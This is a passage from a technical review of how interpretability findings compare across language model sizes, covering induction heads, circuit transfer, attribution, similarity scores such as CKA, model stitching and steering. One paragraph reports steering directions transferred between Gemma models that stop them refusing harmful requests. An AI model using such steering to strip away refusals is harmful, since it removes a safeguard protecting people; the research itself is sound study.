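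In all four sizes, this score began to rise sharply at about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations tend to be high because every curve starts low and rises once. Most of Trott's 16 checkpoints were spaced by doublings, so if one model's score jumped from 0 to 1 at step 512 and another's at step 1,000, their curves would still correlate at 0.87. Real curves rise more gradually, so a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with timing that differs by a factor of about two.

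Trott found small differences between model sizes. Larger models' scores rose earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The timing is therefore only approximately the same across sizes.

Pythia's design may partly explain the common timing, since all the models trained on the same data with the same number of tokens per step. But heads in other families also form early. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes companion work on three models with about a billion parameters, in which previous-token and induction heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. In Pythia, 2 billion tokens is 0.7% of training, which falls within that range, though the range is wide.

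The heads' position varied more. The strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some versions of Pythia-14M and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, attention to the previous token tended only loosely to peak in the middle layers. Because position varies even between models that differ only in their starting weights, comparing one small model with one large model can't show how much of a difference in position is due to size. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment does not show that they have the same effect on the output.

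### Circuits in newer and larger models

The largest recent replication uses models that take images and text. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a certain shape. They used activation patching on individual attention heads, with a different strip and question as the contrasting prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. They identified "binding" heads, which match the question to a panel; "relay" heads, which carry the panel's location to the token where the answer begins; and "gaze" heads, which read the letter.

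Patching the 16 strongest binding heads produced the predicted answer in 85.9% of 500 new cases, while patching random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%. The random heads are a necessary control because a search over 1,152 heads will always rank some at the top. Gandikota and colleagues report that all three kinds of head appear at every size from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. This extends the agreement on function to a model more than ten times the size of the largest one whose circuits Tigges and colleagues examined.

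The evidence on position and concentration is less consistent. *Architecture, Not Scale* found the most important head for indirect objects in layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160M, layer 12 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B and layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, so its relative depth was similar in the two larger models. In Qwen2.5, it was in the last layer of the 0.5B model but in the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. The first layer was also the bottleneck for recalling facts in those two models, so removing a head there may damage nearly everything the model does. The control removed a random head from a middle layer, so it does not rule this out.

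The same study counted how many heads it had to remove from Pythia to destroy 80% of the accuracy on factual questions. It did this once with all the facts that each model knew and once with the 84 facts known to all three models:

| Model | Facts known | Heads removed, all known facts | Heads removed, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 36 | 50 |
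| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 4 | 93 |

On the facts each model knows, recall seems to depend on far fewer attention heads as model size increases. On the facts all the models know, the number of heads falls and then rises. Larger models know harder facts, so the first comparison changes the questions as well as the model. Using shared facts avoids this problem, but those facts are easier than average and limited to what a small model can recall.

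Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested whether a small model's circuit helps to find a large model's. They scored the importance of the 528 heads and MLPs in a 1B Llama-3 model, and trained a matrix to convert these scores into scores for the 700 components of the 3B model. They trained the matrix so that the highest-scoring components would preserve the 3B model's output. For each of six tasks, they tested a matrix trained on the other five. On a measure of how well the chosen components preserve the model's behaviour, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model and 0.25 for a random matrix.

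Shao and colleagues had intended direct search as an upper bound, so the advantage over it probably means that the direct method is inaccurate. The transfer also benefited from related tasks, such as having addition among the training tasks when they tested subtraction. The indirect-object task had no close relative among the other tasks, and its predicted circuit scored 0.31, compared with 0.28 when they scrambled the small model's scores. Results were weaker for larger gaps in size and much weaker for Qwen2.5. So a small model's circuit can be a useful starting point for a slightly larger model of the same family, but the matrix probably doesn't capture a general correspondence between their components.

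### Attribution to the words of a prompt

Input attribution divides responsibility for an output among the tokens of the prompt. Unlike heads and latents, tokens need no matching between models that share a vocabulary. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used input attribution to study errors by Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The researchers started with 265 cases in which the 0.6B model failed to follow an instruction. In one case, the prompt forbade commas and the model wrote one. They identified the first wrong token and a correct alternative, and kept only the cases where substituting the alternative corrected the answer, which left about 55. They then subtracted the correct token's logit from the wrong token's logit and traced this difference back through the layers to the input. An input token has positive relevance if it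 favours the error and negative relevance if it favours the correct alternative.

Tan and colleagues summed the relevance in three parts of the input: the instruction, the rest of the request, and the answer so far. On average, all three sums were more negative in the larger models. They were negative in cases where a larger model corrected the error, but nearly identical across sizes in cases where the error remained.

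Tan and colleagues interpret the shift as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons, by giving more weight to the instruction. But much of the shift follows from how the method works. Relevance divides up the difference between the two logits, which is positive when a model prefers the wrong token and negative when it prefers the right one. Correcting the error should therefore make the total relevance negative almost automatically. The total relevance does not exactly match the logit difference, because this version of the method does not fully preserve the total and they excluded special tokens. The division among the three parts is more informative than the overall shift, since a model could have corrected the error without using the instruction more.

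Competence therefore confounds comparisons of attributions across sizes. Suppose the instruction's relevance is 0 in a small model, while in a large model it is −0.4 when the model corrects the error and 0 when it doesn't. On a test where the large model corrects 80% of the errors, its average relevance is −0.32. On a harder test where it corrects 20%, the average is −0.08. A researcher using the first test would report a sizeable effect of scale, and one using the second would report almost none, even though the models are the same.

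The selection of cases adds to the problem because every case was a clear error by the 0.6B model. Any other model would probably do better on these cases on average, even one of the same size trained from different starting weights. A fairer test would also include errors made by the 4B model and cases that both models get right.

An earlier study, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024), did restrict itself to correct answers. Ye and colleagues gave models a list of examples and asked them to apply the underlying rule to a new case. All but one of the examples fitted two rules. For instance, turning two letters into four could mean adding two letters or doubling the number, but turning three into five rules out doubling. A good attribution method should give this decisive example a high score. They tested Gemma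 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion, and Mistral-7B, and trained each model further on the tasks.

Gradient-based attribution generally became less reliable as models grew. The models had answered correctly, so failure at the task can't explain this. One possible reason is the error that also affects attribution patching, since removing a whole example is a large change. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that erasing examples from the input worked best overall, but they note that the tasks favoured erasure because no model could solve them without the decisive example.

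A measurement can change with model size even when the models use their inputs in the same way. If gradient attribution identifies the decisive example in Gemma-2-2B but misses it in Gemma-2-27B, the attributions will differ even though both models relied on that example. Tan and colleagues used a newer method that modifies the gradients to track contributions more faithfully, but they did not test whether it was equally accurate at all three sizes.

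### Which training data matter

Developers often use small models to choose training data for a large one, which works only if a change in the data affects both similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and an automatic selection method chose the other four. For each of six test sets, they then correlated the small models' losses with those of the 760M models across the ten datasets. A high correlation means that data that help the small model also tend to help the large one.

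The correlations were high for models with 57 million parameters, which were 13 times smaller than the large model. These models used about 175 times less computing power because Khaddaj and colleagues increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. At 40 million parameters, with 370 times less computing power, the correlations remained high on four test sets but weakened on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

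Each of these correlations is based on only ten datasets, so a value of 0.9, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. The datasets also differed greatly from one another, which makes agreement between two models more likely than if the datasets had been small variations on one mixture. When Khaddaj and colleagues compared losses on individual questions instead of averages, the losses still agreed well on most items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but less well on SQuAD.

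Competence mattered less here than for input attribution. On two tests, small models that did no better than guessing still had losses that closely tracked the large model's. After training on better data, a model can assign slightly more probability to the right answer without ever choosing it.

How small a proxy can be depends on its purpose. Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to estimate the influence of individual training examples, but they scored these estimates only on image classifiers. They gave each training image a weight for its effect on a given test image. They then added up the weights in random subsets of the training data to predict the large model's loss on that test image after training on each subset. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.21 with weights from the large model itself and at least 0.19 with weights from smaller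 models, including ones 1,000 times smaller. The small models were almost as good as the large one, but even the large model's weights predicted its losses poorly.

In a third experiment, they used proxy language models to select training data for the 760M model. The benefit started to shrink once the proxy used a quarter of the large model's computing power, although the selected data was still much better than random data. A proxy that is good enough to rank whole datasets may therefore be too small to choose the best documents.

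What makes a training example influential may also change with model size. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which the most influential texts for small models shared many tokens with the output, while larger models depended on more abstract similarities. Its own results for a small model show the same reliance on shared tokens. Wikipedia could therefore help models of two sizes on the same test, but through different articles.

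Agreement on data influence is weak evidence about internal geometry, because researchers calculate it from losses, which depend only on the model's outputs. If a linear map stretched the vectors inside an attention head tenfold in one direction and a later step undid it, the distances between the vectors and their participation ratio would change, but the outputs would not, so every correlation that Khaddaj and colleagues report would stay the same.

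Some of the agreement across sizes may not depend on what the models have learned. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that proxies of a different size gave useful estimates of influence when their architecture resembled the target's. But estimates from language models with random weights also showed meaningful patterns. Shared words may explain these patterns, much as they can make hidden states similar in an untrained model.

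## Direct comparison of two sizes by similarity and transfer

Most of the comparisons so far measured each model separately and then compared the results. Researchers can also run the same texts through two models and score how similar their activations are. These scores are easy to misread because width and depth can raise them even when the models have nothing in common. A more demanding test is to transfer something from one model to the other, such as a direction that makes the first model answer in German, and check whether it still works.

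### Three similarity scores and what they ignore

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. For each model, a researcher subtracts the average hidden state from each text's hidden state, then fills a table with the inner product of every pair of texts. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector. It is 1 if the tables are identical up to a scale factor. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's hidden states doesn't change it. The models can have different widths because each table has one row and one column per text.

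Directions with little variance have little effect on CKA. In an earlier example, one direction held half the variance and 500 minor directions shared the rest. If two such models matched perfectly on the dominant direction and were unrelated in the other 500, their CKA would be 0.998, given enough texts. In models with rogue dimensions, a near-perfect score can therefore come from one or two coordinates.

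Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance, or some other dissimilarity, between every pair of texts within each model, then computes the rank correlation between the two models' lists to test whether they order the pairs in the same way. Rank correlation ignores how much the distances differ, so two models could score highly even if one has tight, well-separated clusters and the other a diffuse cloud.

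The third score, mutual nearest neighbours, measures only local structure. For each text, it measures what share of the k nearest texts the two models have in common. It doesn't depend on how close those neighbours are or on the arrangement of widely separated groups of texts. For example, if recipes, legal contracts and poems each form a cluster, the clusters can change places without affecting the score.

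### Why unrelated representations score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several popular scores are well above zero even for unrelated representations. In CKA, this happens because of the diagonal of the table, which holds each text's inner product with itself. Those entries are large and positive in every model, so any two tables are similar there.

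The effect is easy to calculate for random noise. Suppose both models have width d and all their coordinates are independent random numbers with variance 1. Each of the n diagonal entries is then about d, while the other entries average zero and have a variance of d. If we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel and the diagonal contributes nd². The squared entries of either table add up to about nd² + n²d. Dividing gives

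CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 texts, unrelated noise scores 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. When the two models have different widths, the noise score is the geometric mean of the scores at each width, so it would be 0.73 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Lowering it to 0.03 would take about 100,000 texts.

The inflation persists when the models really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for noise with a shared component and a fixed number of texts, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the true similarity. The same calculation as above gives these values for 1,024 texts:

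| Width of both models | CKA if unrelated | CKA if the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A researcher who compared pairs of small models with pairs of large ones could easily take the rise from 0.57 to 0.85 for convergence.

In real models, the variance is spread much less evenly than in noise, so the effect is usually smaller. The participation ratio determines how much smaller. If we pair the texts of one model with randomly chosen texts of the other, the average CKA over all possible pairings is exactly

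√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the naive participation ratios of the two sets of states. Two models with a participation ratio of 50 would have a baseline of only 0.05 with 1,024 texts. But if the participation ratio grows with model size, so does the baseline.

The other two scores are less prone to this problem. Unrelated models share on average k/(n − 1) of their nearest neighbours at any width, or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024 texts. RSA leaves out each text's comparison with itself, and its baseline stayed near zero in simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

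### Searching over layers, and shuffling as a baseline

Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best score tends to be higher by chance. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M have 6 × 12 = 72 pairs, while Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have 26 × 42 = 1,092. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 72 would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,092 about 3.3. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. Larger models in a family tend to be both wider and deeper, so the search adds to the inflation from width.

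Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one model's states in order, shuffle which text each of the other model's states belongs to, and recompute the score. This destroys any relationship between the models but leaves each model's own geometry intact, including its width and its uneven variance. They typically repeat this 200 times or more and take the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed as a threshold, τ. The calibrated score is

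(observed − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. In the table above, using the unrelated scores as thresholds turns both 0.57 and 0.85 back into 0.25.

If a comparison reports the best score over many pairs of layers, the shuffled baseline has to include the same search. Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all the layers at once, find the best score, and repeat. In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores, but correcting the maximum itself did not.

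Shuffling assumes that the texts are interchangeable, but tokens from the same passage are not, so a researcher who compares token states has to keep each passage together when shuffling. The baseline also doesn't separate similarity that the models learned from similarity that they inherit from the texts. Shuffling real texts breaks the similarity that comes from shared words, which is present even in untrained models, so that similarity counts as agreement between the models. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero for two unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise rather than text.

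### What survived calibration

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with 1,024 pairs of images and texts, three families of language models and five of image models, making 204 pairs of models. They then correlated each similarity score with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

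| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for a limited number of inputs | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend in the global scores disappeared, while the trend in the neighbourhood scores hardly changed. Global similarity stayed significantly above chance for all 204 pairs, but it no longer clearly increased with capability. The trend in linear CKA largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained.

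Although the models agreed on neighbours, a version of CKA that responds only to very close points showed no significant agreement for many pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on which items are near one another but not on the distances between them.

This result comes from comparing image models with language models, so it doesn't settle what happens within a family. Two sizes of Pythia share their architecture and training data, so their global geometry could agree much more. Theories of very wide networks predict that it should. Gröger and colleagues compared different sizes within two families of image models, but only to show that the threshold rises with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88). They don't report how similar the sizes were after calibration. Running the same procedure on a language-model family would take little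 compute, since the 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA.

### Underestimates from missing neurons

CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied a version that already corrects for a limited number of inputs. If a researcher records only Q₁ neurons from one population and Q₂ from the other, this version multiplies the true CKA by roughly

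1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)],

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the true participation ratios. Two perfectly aligned populations with a participation ratio of 300 would score only 0.40 if the researcher recorded 200 neurons from each. The shortfall arises because each population's comparison with itself, in the denominator of CKA, uses the same neurons twice and comes out too large.

As with the participation ratio, this bias matters for language models only if someone discards coordinates or treats the models as samples from one unlimited population of neurons. For example, randomly picking 768 coordinates from a model with 4,096 to match a smaller model would lower the CKA score, and it is unnecessary because CKA doesn't need equal widths. If the models are treated as samples from one population, a perfectly aligned pair with a participation ratio of 300 would score 0.72 if both models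 had a width of 768 and 0.93 if both had a width of 4,096.

As width grows, uncorrected CKA overestimates similarity more, and the version corrected for inputs underestimates it less, so both make wide models look more alike than narrow ones. A rise in CKA with model size is weak evidence of convergence under either estimator unless the researcher has calculated how much of the rise width alone would produce.

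### Comparing the directions of SAE latents

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether two models arrange features, rather than texts, similarly. They tested whether the latents' directions for related concepts have the same relations in both models.

Latents have no natural order, so Lan and colleagues first had to match them. They ran both models on the same web text and paired each latent in the smaller model with the latent in the larger one whose activity correlated best with it. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

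They then compared the paired directions using RSA and SVCCA. SVCCA keeps the high-variance part of each set of vectors, finds the linear combinations of coordinates that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations. Unlike CKA, it ignores stretching within the part it keeps. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| Score | Matched latents | Randomly paired latents |
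|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

Both scores are far above the baseline, so a search over layers can't explain them. The gap between them is plausible because directions in a wide space are nearly perpendicular. Most pairs of latents are therefore almost equally far apart, and small overlaps determine the order of their distances. Those overlaps could easily differ between the two models even if the main directions match. In terms of the five meanings of invariance, the matched latents have similar geometry up to a linear map, but the orderings of their distances are only weakly similar.

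The 0.70 describes only the latents that had a good partner. Lan and colleagues say they don't expect whole feature spaces to match. They also found that similar activity doesn't guarantee similar geometry: a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could have an SVCCA of only 0.03. Factors other than size also affect the score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width and depth but scored only 0.3 at a late layer. Their SAEs differed in type and dictionary size.

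Lan and colleagues also used SVCCA to compare groups of latents with related meanings in layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M. The 24 emotion latents scored 0.83 and the 228 time latents scored 0.59. SVCCA is higher by chance when there are fewer items, and random pairings scored 0.15 for emotions and 0.05 for time. Subtracting these baselines narrows the gap from 0.24 to 0.14, so emotions still look more similar across the two sizes than time does.

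Another comparison of the same two Gemma models shows that the matching step is essential. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map from the 16,384 latent directions at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B to the 16,384 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, pairing them in the order the two dictionaries happened to list them. The error was about 114, much smaller than for random matrices, and they call this strong evidence that the two feature spaces are linearly related.

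The error is what chance would produce. Each latent direction has length 1, so the table of 2B directions has size √16,384 = 128. A linear map from 3,584 coordinates can fit about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared size of a table with 16,384 unrelated rows. That leaves an error of 128 × √0.78, or about 113. The random matrices presumably had larger errors because their entries were larger. Latent 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 500 in the other, so we should expect a chance result, and it does not count against the hypothesis.

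### Emotion concepts in two Llama models

Using a set of known concepts avoids the matching problem. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used 21 emotion categories, such as "hopeful", "guilty" and "neutral". For each emotion, it averaged a model's final-token states over several short passages describing someone with that emotion, then subtracted the average over all 21. It computed the cosine similarity of all 210 pairs of emotions within each model and used RSA to compare these similarities between models.

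Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which the study counts as two of its five main model families, correlated at 0.92. This was the highest correlation between any two of those families, and the lowest was 0.74. The two Llama models therefore rank the similarities between emotions in nearly the same order. But this is one pair of sizes, and it mixes two generations of Llama. Meta also made the 3B model by pruning the 8B and training the result to imitate larger Llama models, so the two are more closely related than separately trained sizes would be. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, from different companies, still correlated at 0.81, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on belonging to one family.

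The order of the similarities can stay the same while their values change. Across the twelve models, the spread of the dissimilarities between emotions fell sharply with model size (rank correlation −0.89). RSA can't detect this change because it uses only ranks. It also becomes unreliable when a model's states all point in nearly the same direction. The base version of Gemma-3 1B had an average cosine of 0.997 between states, and it correlated at about 0.20 with every other model.

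Measurement settings had a larger effect than the change from 3B to 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, emotion vectors taken from text the model generated correlated at only 0.355 with vectors taken from passages it read. Vectors from 8-bit and 16-bit runs of the same generation procedure correlated at 0.527. For Mistral 7B, the two correlations were 0.091 and 0.215. A low correlation between two sizes measured by different groups would therefore be very weak evidence of an effect of size.

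### Stitching one model onto another

A similarity score doesn't show whether the shared structure affects either model's output. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by running a text through the first part of one model, converting the hidden state, and passing it through the later layers of the other model. The conversion, called a stitch, is an affine map: it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

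They trained one map in each direction on web text, to predict the other model's hidden state for the same token. An extra term in the training objective rewarded the two maps for undoing each other. For each pair of models, they fixed a layer in the smaller one and chose the layer in the larger one with the highest SVCCA. In Gemma, this paired layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, at almost the same relative depth. The table gives the next-token loss on new text, where lower is better:

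| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All the stitched models still predict text far better than uniform guessing among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.5. Because the text was new, overfitting can't explain the result. This is good evidence that much of what each model's later layers need can be recovered linearly from the other's hidden states.

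Chen and colleagues describe the stitched performance as close to that of the original models and limited by the weaker one. That fits GPT-2, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one gives almost exactly the small model's loss. It fits Gemma less well. Going from the 2B to the 9B gives a loss of 3.28, well above the 2.52 that the 2B achieves alone, so the map loses information that the 2B has. Compared with the intact 9B, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average (a geometric mean).

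Converting a small model's state to the large model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. This result is weaker than it seems, because almost any matrix that maps 2,304 coordinates into 3,584 can be undone exactly, and the training rewarded reversible maps. The opposite round trip, which compresses 3,584 coordinates into 2,304, raised Gemma's loss by 13%.

### What transferred and what did not

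The same maps can carry an SAE from one model to another. A researcher converts the large model's state to the small model's space, applies the small model's SAE, and converts the result back. Because both conversions are affine, the three steps amount to a new SAE for the large model. Without further training, this transferred SAE worked poorly. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.42 in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.11 to 0.39 in GPT-2, and from 0.17 to 0.52 in Pythia. One reason in Gemma is that the transferred SAE's directions can span at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions. But when Chen and colleagues used a transferred SAE as the starting point for training, they needed 30% to 50% less computing power to train an SAE for Pythia-160M to high accuracy.

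Probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the hidden state, transferred better. On most of the eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M also worked on converted states from Pythia-160M. The exceptions were recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same transferred latents restored its accuracy on these two tasks, so the conversion had preserved the information, but the probe's original weights no longer fitted it.

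The clearest failures came from steering, which means changing a hidden state along some direction to alter the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues computed a direction for each of 20 European languages from the difference between its average state and the average for English. They then counted how often a steered Gemma model answered English prompts in that language. These are some of the rates:

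| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B's own directions worked 32% of the time and the transferred ones 22%. These averages make transfer look more successful than it was, because the 9B's own directions failed almost completely for several languages, including French, for which the transferred direction worked much better. Those failures seem to come from how the 9B's own direction or its strength was set. In the six languages where the 9B's own direction worked more than half the time, it averaged 75% and the transferred one 34%.

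Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text. The two sizes may represent rare languages differently, or the map may be less accurate for those languages. It was trained on mostly English web pages, so errors on Czech barely affected its training. The same explanation could account for the results of the probes for code and language. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their weak results on following format instructions, where the steering directions came from prompts containing chat-formatting tokens that were missing from the map's training data. Training a map on a balanced mix of languages would show which explanation is right.

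Some kinds of latent also transferred more reliably than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They called a latent structural if it was active on all the versions, such as one for a comma in a list, and semantic otherwise. In GPT-2, structural latents mostly kept their effect on the output, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. That would fit the toy models of superposition in which common features get directions first. However, the structural and semantic labels are noisy, and transfer was measured only by a correlation.

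Bello and colleagues report more uniform success with steering. They mapped layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B (77% of the way up) to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48%) and transferred directions for 13 multiple-choice tasks about attitudes, such as whether the model endorses deontology or believes that humans are watching it. For each question, they measured how strongly the 9B model favored one answer when steered with its own direction and when steered with the transferred one. The average correlations between the two sets of measurements ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

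These correlations can't be read as success rates, because both sets of preferences come from the same 9B model answering the same questions. They would correlate perfectly with no steering at all, and weak steering in a random direction would also give a high correlation. A comparison with random directions would show how much the transferred direction contributes. The mapping as written also mistakenly adds its constant vector to the converted direction. A steering direction is a difference between two averages, so the constant should cancel, and Chen and colleagues left it out.

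The refusal test is more convincing because it includes the unsteered model as a baseline. Directions transferred from the 2B to the 9B, or the reverse, stopped the models from refusing harmful requests about as effectively as each model's own directions did, though the test used only 15 responses for each steering strength.

Bello and colleagues report that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear one. Chen and colleagues cite *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) as an example of transferring steering directions between model sizes with linear maps. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Bello and colleagues, the larger model had at most about four times as many parameters as the smaller one. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters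 could steer one with 70 billion.

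## Matching inputs and settings before comparing sizes

In many of the comparisons so far, changing the text, layer or tool affected the result more than changing the model size did. Some studies varied only the inputs to a fixed model, and they show how large a difference could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

### How vocabulary changes a dimension estimate

Osman and colleagues tested how an intrinsic-dimension estimate depends on the variety of final words. They collected Wikipedia passages that each end with a noun, with three full sentences of earlier context, and recorded the hidden state of that noun. Every dataset had 10,000 passages, but the number of distinct nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. They estimated the dimension with Gride, which compares each state's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with its distance to the (k/2)-th, for values of k from 16 to 512.

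Estimates were low for datasets with few nouns, and adding nouns lowered them further. For datasets with many nouns, the estimates were higher and rose as nouns were added, until they levelled off.

Counting neighbours explains where the switch occurs. Assume that states of the same noun lie closer to one another than to states of other nouns. If N passages contain n nouns equally often, each noun has m = N/n passages. As long as k is smaller than m, both neighbours that Gride uses can belong to the same noun as the starting point, so the estimate describes how one noun varies with its context. Once k reaches m, the k-th neighbour has to belong to a different noun. The switch therefore begins at m = k, or

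n = N/k.

It ends when k/2 also reaches m, because both neighbours then belong to other nouns and the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged. With 10,000 passages and k = 128, the switch begins at about 78 nouns:

| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | same noun | same noun |
| 100 | 100 | same noun | different noun |
| 250 | 40 | different noun | different noun |

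The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it correctly predicted the switch in all eight models, including four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The agreement among the Pythia models is good evidence that states cluster by word at every size. It is not good evidence that the dimension is the same, because any model with such clusters would switch at the same point.

A researcher could easily create a size effect this way. Suppose the texts contain 100 nouns, k is 32, and the researcher runs 10,000 passages through a small model but only 1,000 through a large one to save computing time. Each noun then has 100 passages in the small model and 10 in the large one, so the small model's estimate describes the contexts of single nouns, while the large model's estimate describes the arrangement of different nouns.

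Using identical passages may not be enough if m is close to k. In Qwen3-8B, nearly all the closest neighbours shared the same word in the early and middle layers, but in the most varied datasets the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers. Datasets at the switching point also showed a second peak in dimension in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact of the switch. If word clusters loosened earlier in a larger model, this peak would move with model size. It is safer to choose k well away from m and to report the share of same-word neighbours for every model.

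The choice of vocabulary can reverse a result. In a natural sample of 10,000 passages, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, or roughly 4 passages per noun and 230 per preposition. At k = 128, the noun estimate was therefore based mostly on comparisons between different words, while the preposition estimate was based mostly on comparisons between uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues limited both classes to 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

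### How a change of corpus can hide a circuit

Attribution scores can depend just as strongly on the texts. Sarkar and Deka tested whether 56 latents that earlier researchers had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M would rank highly by their scores. On prompts written for that task, the top 5% of latents included 55 of the 56, a recall of 0.982. On general text from the Pile, recall fell to 0.04, or about two latents. If they used the same 5% cutoff for both, that is no better than chance, since a random 5% of the dictionary would include about three of them.

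The 0.982 figure is less impressive than it looks because at most 8% of the latents scored above zero on the agreement prompts. Stricter cutoffs are more informative. The top 2% included 43 of the 56 latents and the top 1% included 24, whereas chance would put about one or fewer in each.

The model was the same throughout. Someone who used agreement prompts for a small model and general text for a large one would wrongly conclude that the circuit disappears as models get larger. Using general text for both could hide a real difference, because recall would be near zero in both models even if only one of them had the circuit.

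### Why shuffling can raise or lower the dimension

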